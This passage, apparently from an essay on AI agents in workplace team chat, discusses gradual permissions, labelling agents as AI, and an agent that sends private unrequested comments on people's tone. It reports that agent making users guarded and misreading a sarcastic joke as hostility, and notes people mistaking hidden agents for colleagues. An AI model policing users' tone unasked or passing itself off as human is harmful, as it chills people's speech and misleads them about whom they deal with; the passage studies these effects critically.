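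Teams could also begin with an agent that answers only when tagged, and let it react unprompted once they know it better. Qadri and colleagues recommend this gradual approach for an agent's powers in general. One team they studied treated its agent as a new employee and gave it only low-stakes work in the team's own chat. These ideas from interviews are reasonable, but the study did not test whether teams with more control trusted their agent more or worked better. The teams that customised their agents may already have liked them.

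### Disclosure

The experiment with hidden agents showed that people can easily mistake an agent for a colleague. An AI label protects against this mistake and lets people judge an agent's apology by what they know about software. It can also lead to worse treatment, as it did for players labelled as AI in the bargaining game. That risk is a reason to let people handle some negotiations themselves rather than to conceal the agent, since the other side has an interest in knowing whom it is dealing with.

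Labelling an agent as an AI does not answer the deception argument, because Sparrow's elderly owners already knew that their dogs were robots, and Miriam could see that Paro was a machine. A notice describing the agent's conduct would be more useful, because it would correct beliefs that people act on. It might state that the agent apologises automatically, that asking it to post less has no lasting effect unless somebody changes its settings, and that it does not pass on private messages. The notice would have to be kept up to date, because one that an update had made false would do more harm than none. No experiment covered here compared such a notice with a plain AI label, or checked whether people remembered either one after a month of friendly messages.

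### Private comments about tone

Team Agent privately commented on how people wrote, which made some of them guarded. The obvious remedy is to turn these comments off unless a person asks for them, and several users would have welcomed that. One told Qadri and colleagues that feedback on behaviour was a manager's job and should never come from an agent. Another would accept career advice from senior colleagues but would strongly dislike getting it from any agent.

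A complete ban would give up a possible benefit, though. One manager could imagine behaving badly in the team chat when nobody was willing to object, and thought it would be good if the agent objected. People with power over others may hear few honest complaints, and an agent doesn't risk losing a promotion by making one. But the manager was describing a perfect world, and the actual agent had mistaken a sarcastic joke for hostility.

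The subject of a private message also matters. Another interviewee was glad when the agent pointed out that some work had drifted from the team's plan. An agent can compare work with a plan, but to judge mood it needs to know the people and their jokes. A team could therefore allow private reminders about tasks by default and comments on tone only on request. If it wanted the agent to intervene against abuse, it could agree on a short written rule and tell everyone what would trigger a message.

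The evidence for this limit is only indirect. It comes from a few interviewees' reports, and no study has compared teams with and without such messages. A company that already runs these agents could make this comparison fairly easily by turning off the comments on tone for a random half of its teams. It could then count how much people wrote in the shared channel and ask them whether they still felt they had to sound cheerful.
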